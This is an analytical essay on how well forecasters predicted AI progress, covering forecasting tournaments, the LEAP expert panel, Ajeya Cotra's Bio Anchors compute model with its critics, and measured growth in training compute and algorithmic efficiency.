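Although experts were more accurate on the AI questions, they were no more accurate than superforecasters across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

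One reason is that the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

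Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, as well as to better knowledge.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions asked about rare events that did not happen, and always predicting that such events won't happen scores perfectly until one does. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, because people's errors partly cancel. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

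The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the correlation between accuracy and those views was close to zero. This is not very surprising, because few of the resolved questions touched on what people disagreed about, such as whether people could keep control of very capable AI. People who expect the same rate of progress can still disagree about whether it will be safe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

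A question more relevant to the dispute is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a no would multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about 1.1.

### The AI 2025 survey

A later group of forecasters came much closer on benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. As in a tournament, 421 people answered precise questions about the end of 2025 and the organisers promised to score their answers, but there were no prizes.

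Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. RE-Bench measures research engineering, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The other three benchmarks cover software repairs, security contests and simple computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
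|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks almost perfect, but partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was open. That score was higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers, and the 40% combines both groups. A low starting figure may have made the Cybench forecast less accurate. Respondents saw a best score of 35% because the organisers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45%.

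Even precise questions can become hard to score. One was whether OpenAI would report a "high" risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI then replaced its rating system, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, an outcome the median respondent had given a 30% chance.

The respondents were not typical. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted benchmarks at least as well as the others. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view was right.

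Ajeya Cotra, who created Bio Anchors, came third. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel in June 2025 to follow opinion more closely. It began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

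AI soon reached or came close to several of the panel's forecasts:

| Measure | Median expert forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after 20 December 2025 |
| Longest software task with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader's comment there points out that the relevant set in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, had only 15 problems. A score of 33% meant five solutions, and earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the percentage suggests, though the forecast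 for 2030 still came true about five years early.

The task-length forecast was less clearly wrong. METR's best measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April and doubled before the survey closed, but it was still below the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

### A vote share presented as a probability

The panel's best-known result needed a correction. Its organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Their first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But they had asked the experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match.

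The expected share of panelists who will choose a scenario is easy to confuse with the probability that most of them will choose it. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 30% of colleagues will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everybody will call it rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 30%, but the first sees no chance that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 30% chance.

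Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, pointed out the error. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, saying that predicting a panel's later verdict is a recognised way to reward forecasts on questions with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question, but a predicted vote share is still not a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute then changed the text, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*. The text now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

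### The panel's dates for AGI

For results published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

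The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that no agreement comes this century, so they are earlier than the years in which the panel sees an even chance. For the experts:

chance by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The experts also gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2065 if it arrives this century. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives an overall 50% chance of arrival by about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

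The superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Over nine months, they had also raised their estimate of the impact AI would have by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared how forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself had fared over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached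 40% a year before that.

Some of his comparisons do not fully match the original figures. He puts the LiveCodeBench Pro record at 53% by the end of 2025, but the institute reported 33%. Both exceed his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026. He also writes that most people expected a three-hour task length by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The institute dates METR's measurement of 3.1 hours to 8 May, and that result exceeded only the public's median forecast of three hours.

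A third comparison is of the share of work that people do with AI's help. Todd says most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, while the outcome was 5.7%. But the panel's organisers had shown respondents a starting figure of 2%, which later data raised to about 4.1%. Forecasters who started from 2% expected the share to double. If the revised figure is right, it grew by only about 40%, so they underestimated the share but overestimated its growth.

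Todd's ranking fits the 2022 tournament better than the panel's 2026 results, in which superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. His verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of the ranking. He says readers would have done well to take "six months" as six to 18 months, which is a generous allowance. Leaders also rarely include probabilities or exact tests in their public remarks, and many of their predictions of human-level or superhuman AI are for dates as late as 2029.

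### Why so many forecasts were too low

Superforecasters often start from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. This could explain their caution about the Olympiad, but a recent trend is also a base rate, and in 2022 a rule that followed trends did at least as well as people. Epoch AI read the reasons given for the low Cybench forecasts and found that some respondents had not extended the benchmark's trend. Todd had noticed that AI was improving faster after 2024, but he often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. The mistake was more in giving too much weight to periods of slower progress than in using past data at all.

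People also misread how benchmark scores rise. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so the same amount of progress adds few points near the bottom and many in the middle. A common way to straighten the curve is:

progress = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The first-year rise on MATH was more than seven times the forecast rise in percentage points, but only about four times on this scale. The curve therefore explains part of the forecast error, but a large error remains.

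Lack of domain knowledge helps explain why superforecasters did worse than experts in 2022, but it cannot explain why the experts' forecasts were also too low, or why Wei was more pessimistic than Hypermind's forecasters.

The choice of questions also affects how often forecasts turn out too low. Researchers build benchmarks from problems that AI cannot yet solve, and companies then work hard to raise their scores. Forecasters do not underestimate every kind of progress, and they were too optimistic about the altered images in Steinhardt's contest, SWE-bench Verified and climate technology. A review done before the deadline, like Todd's, also finds more forecasts that were too low, because a forecast cannot be shown to be too high until the deadline passes. The experts' median forecasts for 2030 on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still too low, since AI had reached them by September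 2026.

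## Estimating the computation human-level AI needs from biology

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, but Ajeya Cotra also estimated the computation needed to train one. She wrote her forecast, Bio Anchors, for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She was forecasting transformative AI, by which she meant AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

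### What a developer could afford

Cotra built a probability distribution over the training compute that a transformative model would need with the algorithms of 2020. For each later year, she compared this requirement with what the biggest spender could buy:

P(affordable in a given year) = P(FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020 ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on one training run)

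Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* explains Ajeya Cotra's assumptions. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years, passing $100 billion by 2040.

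For example, if algorithms also become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, their efficiency will double eight times in the twenty years to 2040, a 256-fold increase.

compute that $100 billion buys: 10¹⁷ × 256 × 100 billion = 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

equivalent with 2020 algorithms: 2.6 × 10³⁰ × 256 = about 7 × 10³² FLOP

The chance that training is affordable in 2040 is then the probability that it requires less than 7 × 10³² FLOP. In the full model, all three trends eventually level off.

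### From a brain to a training run

Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much computation would be required. She started from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplied it by ten because she thought AI designs in 2020 were less efficient than brains. She therefore estimated that a transformative model would perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to do what a person does in one second.

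Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. She thought an ordinary neural network working at human speed performs 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

Bigger models need more training data. Based on published experiments, Cotra estimated that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. Her formula for the whole training run was:

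training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant. K × P^0.8 is the number of data points, about 22 trillion for the median model. H is the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for starting a company.

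The formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP, for a horizon of 32 seconds, and about a million times more for a horizon of a year. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Existing training methods were far less efficient. AlphaStar had played 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought developers might have to train a model to be good at learning, as evolution did with animals, and in evolution feedback came only about once a generation.

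She also saw several ways around long horizons. People could reward good steps without waiting for the final result. A model could learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones.

### The other anchors and their weights

Three of Cotra's six anchors use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor keeps the brain-like computing speed and a horizon of years, but replaces the number of parameters with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA.

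The other two skip the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds (about 32 years) to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then added three orders of magnitude, partly because AI models need far more data than children do. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time:

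10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
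| None of these is enough | Higher | 10% |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She argued that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI, or at least made a lot of money on the way. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and had little effect on the others.

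She used a similar argument against the genome anchor. She estimated that it would have cost about $200 million to train a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person if the number of parameters had to match a small brain, but only about $2 million if it had to match a genome. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models, so the lower figure was hard to believe.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something needing less computation would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find some shortcuts, but not enough to bring the horizon down to minutes. For the last 10% of the weight, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

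Some early readers accepted the method but not this distribution. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, as quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Cotra released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*. One reader of the post compared the report to a proper climate model and called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower.

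### The dates, and the revision of 2022

The model gave a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI might arrive later than affordable training if developers lacked data, or earlier if they found a cheaper way to build it. Cotra thought these possibilities roughly cancelled out, and her own forecast was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

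In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. She also gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She revised her forecast partly because she now thought that AI could be transformative with less ability than she had assumed, and that training on short tasks might be enough. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast. The first reason changes what she was forecasting, so the ten-year shift overstates the change in how fast she expected AI to progress.

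In 2022, however, the Chinchilla experiments showed that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not to that number raised to the power 0.8, so a brain-sized model would need more data than Cotra had assumed. But a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that the same experiments made brain size a poor guide to model size. Brains can't easily get more data, because that takes a longer life, so evolution may have made them larger than an AI with plenty of data needs to be.

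### Why nobody can score the requirement yet

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander argued that the framework had held up because AI had improved mainly through more compute, and effective compute was still a workable measure of progress. He thought the forecast date was wrong because of one growth rate. Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the observed rates, Davidson's version of the model gives human-level AI in 2030, which Alexander says "matches the current vibes".

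In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that estimating the compute requirement is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The critic argued that multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two, but not when one of them has no connection to the truth, and that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method that produced them is unsound. The critic thought the worms in the evolution anchor should have made this obvious.

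Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs. Both are judging Cotra's model against today's forecasts rather than a known outcome.

A simple calculation shows how little the requirement has been tested. It starts with the 10²³ FLOP that Alexander gives for the leading model of 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate until it reaches each anchor's median.

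| Anchor | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates in the middle column are earlier than Cotra's because her trends level off. The later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early, since companies can't keep raising their spending so quickly.

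The lifetime anchor's median date has passed. By late 2026 effective compute was about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP on this calculation, and economic growth had not sped up tenfold. This is mild evidence against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5% weight, and half of its distribution lies above the median. A model trained in 2026 might also take a few years to affect growth. The other five anchors' dates are still in the future, so it is too early to tell which of them is most accurate.

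Alexander also defends the anchors by pointing out that the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network would barely change the forecast. That is true, but it follows from how Cotra weighted the anchors. She put 35% of her probability on anchors below the medium horizon and 35% on higher requirements, so the median was bound to fall near the medium-horizon figure, whether or not that figure is right.

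He is less convincing when he says that the choice of horizon hardly matters beside the growth rate. At the growth Cotra expected, the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are 13 years apart, while correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years. The growth error explains why 2052 now looks late, but someone who wants a date today still has to choose among anchors that differ by many orders of magnitude.

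Alexander considers the anchor based on seconds "ruled out", because METR has shown that AI can do most tasks that take people seconds, and human-level AI has not arrived. He confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task an AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. A model trained mostly to predict the next word has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, even if it can finish a task that takes a person a day.

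If anything, progress since 2020 favours short horizons. Cotra expected short-horizon networks to speed up or automate more than 5% of valuable work, and her examples included routine coding and customer service. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories. But developers have since added training on longer tasks, so this does not show that short-horizon training alone would be enough for transformative AI.

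### Yudkowsky on biology and new paradigms

The best-known attack on Bio Anchors is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the last of these. His example was Moravec, whose hardware forecast held up much better than his date for human-level AI.

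Yudkowsky compared the method to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Nobody would take this seriously, because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he thought the same objection applied to computation.

Cotra corrected one of Moravec's mistakes by including training, but this doesn't show that her larger figure is correct. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case in a Cold Takes post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that biology can suggest how much compute would surely be enough, even if it can't show how much is necessary. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with an upper limit of this kind, because he was confident that people could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. But an upper limit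 of 10⁴¹ FLOP is far too loose to give a useful date, and Cotra's median depends on how she distributed probability below it.

His second objection was that researchers would reach human-level AI through a new kind of method rather than by making the methods of 2020 steadily more efficient. He argued that if algorithms merely halve the compute needed every two or three years, the technology of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo used, which he plainly thought it could not.

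Christiano replied with an experiment on chess programs, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Modern software would have let the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship use about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of its compute by a factor of far more than 1,000. This supports Cotra's emphasis on hardware, but Christiano added that old programs basically can't reach modern strength by using more compute. The gain from better algorithms depends on the level of performance, so a single number for it can be badly misleading.

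According to Astral Codex Ten, no shift large enough to break the model had occurred by February 2026. The closest was in 2024, when developers began to get better answers by letting models reason for longer. The critic on LessWrong says this is exactly what Yudkowsky meant. Cotra's formula does leave out this extra reasoning, because it includes only the compute used in training. But the new models are still large neural networks, so this is a much smaller change than the replacement of deep learning that Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind.

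Yudkowsky also expected AI earlier than Cotra did, and so far the trend has moved in his direction. His forecasts are hard to score because he gave few numbers, apart from an even-odds bet on 2030 that Alexander describes as not totally serious. He also noted that Cotra's date was about 30 years away, as forecasts of human-level AI often are. That date did not follow from the anchors alone, since with the growth that actually occurred, the medium-horizon requirement was only about 11 years away in 2020.

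### Critics of the inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist thought that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackaged an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added in passing that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and based that forecast on a single paper about image classifiers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made a similar complaint in 2022, that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the growth rates. Moore's law was not the main problem. The objection about neglected growth rates has held up best, because the forecast of algorithmic progress was the input that went most wrong.

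Even someone experimenting with the model could miss this. In 2022 Alexander changed the weights, slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the share of GDP available for training, lowered economic growth and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But he had changed all these inputs at once, so the faster algorithmic progress, which makes the date earlier, partly offset the slower hardware progress and lower spending, which make it later. Changing one input at a time would have been a much better test of how much each one mattered.

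Another early user adjusted each input using their own judgment and got a median of about 2030. When a critic suggested that the user had chosen inputs to fit an existing intuition, the user replied that working with the model had changed that intuition. Either way, the same framework could produce 2030 or 2050, so the answer depended mostly on the inputs.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had published aggressive and conservative versions, with medians of about 2040 and 2090, but each still used fixed growth rates. Growth has since been much faster than those rates allowed, which supports Hobbhahn's objection. Distributions would have given more probability to dates around 2030, but they would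 not have corrected the median by themselves, because a distribution centred on too low a growth rate still gives a median that is too late.

Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. His version of the model gave 2036 as the median year for training to become affordable. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI. Hobbhahn's objection to the fixed growth rates can now be checked, but his dates, like Cotra's, depend on a compute requirement that nobody has measured.

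## Predicting the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency

The other half of a compute-based forecast is how fast effective compute grows, which anyone can check. This growth depends on spending, FLOP per dollar, the length of training runs and algorithmic progress.

### What Cotra and Davidson assumed

Later reviewers disagree about what these forecasts predicted. Astral Codex Ten attributes a forecast of 3.6-fold yearly growth to both Cotra and Davidson, but Davidson's interactive model gives about 2.5-fold with its original settings. Cotra's assumptions can produce either figure, depending on the years chosen.

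From 2025 on, her doubling times of two years for spending and about two and a half years for both computing per dollar and algorithms give:

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.5 times a year

She expected spending to grow much faster before 2025. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, which would cost $3 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. To reach her forecast of $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to grow 3.2-fold a year, which raises total growth to 5.6-fold a year. Total growth averages about 3.7-fold a year over the whole decade.

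Davidson's model built up spending from three trends. World output grew 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grew 19%, and the share of computing used for training grew 55%:

1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 = 1.9 times a year

At these settings, algorithms improved only about 1.25-fold a year, although Davidson's written report put the actual rate at roughly twofold. Using that rate would raise the model's total from 2.5 to about 4.

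The observed compute figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. That page has no figure for algorithms, so the last column uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate of threefold growth. Every number is a yearly growth factor.

| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
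| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | Slightly above 1 | 1.5 since 2023 |
| Physical training compute | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |

Astral Codex Ten gives an observed total of 10.7 instead of 15, because it uses 3.6-fold growth in physical compute.

Cotra predicted physical compute very well up to 2025. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year, so her $1 billion training run would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

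Forecasts of chip prices are harder to score because computing per dollar improves in jumps. It was almost flat from 2023 until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cotra's forecast would have looked too optimistic in early 2024, but it looks slightly pessimistic over the whole period.

The length of training runs has no separate row because the spending figure already includes it. A run that lasts twice as long on rented chips costs twice as much. Length needs its own row only if "spending" means the price of the machines. Astral Codex Ten counts it separately and notes that Cotra and Davidson both ignored it.

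Longer training runs have helped training compute grow faster than the power of the largest computers, but runs can't keep getting longer for long. A developer who trains one model for years ends up with outdated chips and methods, while competitors keep releasing new models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that even if developers accepted runs of up to three years, they would reach that limit around 2031, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2039.

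### Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude

Small differences in yearly growth have a large effect on forecast dates. If growth is constant, the number of years needed to reach a target is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year (the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor). The gap between the leading model of 2020 and the middle of Cotra's anchors, for example, is roughly ten orders of magnitude.

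| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 25 | 2045 |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 9.7 | Late 2029 |
| 15-fold | 1.18 | 8.5 | Mid-2028 |

The difference between 2.5 and 3.6 amounts to seven years, so it matters which one a critic treats as Cotra's forecast. The difference between 10.7 and 15 amounts to only about one year.

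The faster rates may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute* points out that once they have most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production, and companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI. If physical compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and closing the whole gap would take about 11 years.

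Cotra's slowdown in spending from 2025 may turn out to be right in kind but several years too early.

### How the algorithmic forecast went wrong

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown took six image-classification programs released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the breakthrough program of 2012. The 2019 program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

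Cotra also had two older comparisons. The running time of commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems, on fixed hardware, halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, as Christiano summarised it for Cotra, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she reasoned that researchers had worked directly on these narrow problems and could easily see whether they were making progress, but couldn't do the same for transformative AI because nobody had built it. In her view, progress would have to come indirectly, from better image or language models, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She added that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and that some readers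 would adjust the other way.

Her adjustment caused less than a third of the error. These are the total gains from 2020 to 2025 at each rate:

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain over five years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's (1.32-fold a year) | 4 times | 0.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown's, unadjusted (1.68-fold) | 13 times | 1.1 |
| Threefold a year | 243 times | 2.4 |

Her forecast fell short by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The error would have been 0.5 orders of magnitude smaller if she had not adjusted the image result. The remaining 1.3 come from using progress in image classification to predict progress in language models.

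### Why the measurements disagree

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the level of performance the researcher holds fixed, as Christiano's chess comparison suggested. Hernandez and Brown fixed a level that a program had already reached in 2012. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of Cotra's error to this choice, because the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. An old method already works well on an easy task, so a newer one can save little compute, but the old method might need an absurd amount of compute for a hard task.

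*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. It found that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year at reaching a given ability on that scale.

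The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models by ability and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach each group falls. In three of the groups, the compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. A commenter found these rates plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. They also thought a threefold yearly rate was too low, because measuring text prediction misses gains from later training and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

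| What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7-fold |
| Accuracy at predicting text | About 3-fold |
| Ability on a scale that combines benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| Ability group, in the forum post | 16- to 26-fold |

The last figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier. A small company can cheaply match last year's best model through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the existing one, but a company trying to surpass every existing model has no better one to learn from. Forecasting when AI will first reach a new level requires the rate at the frontier, which is probably closer to the figures in the middle of the table.

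Gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on the amount of compute, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In an illustration with invented numbers, this design might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

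This means that a company can get two different answers from the same two models. Davidson imagines a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. There are two ways to calculate the gain:

at the 2026 scale: the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3 times

at the 2025 scale: the new algorithms, limited to 10²⁵ FLOP, do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain is 2.5 times

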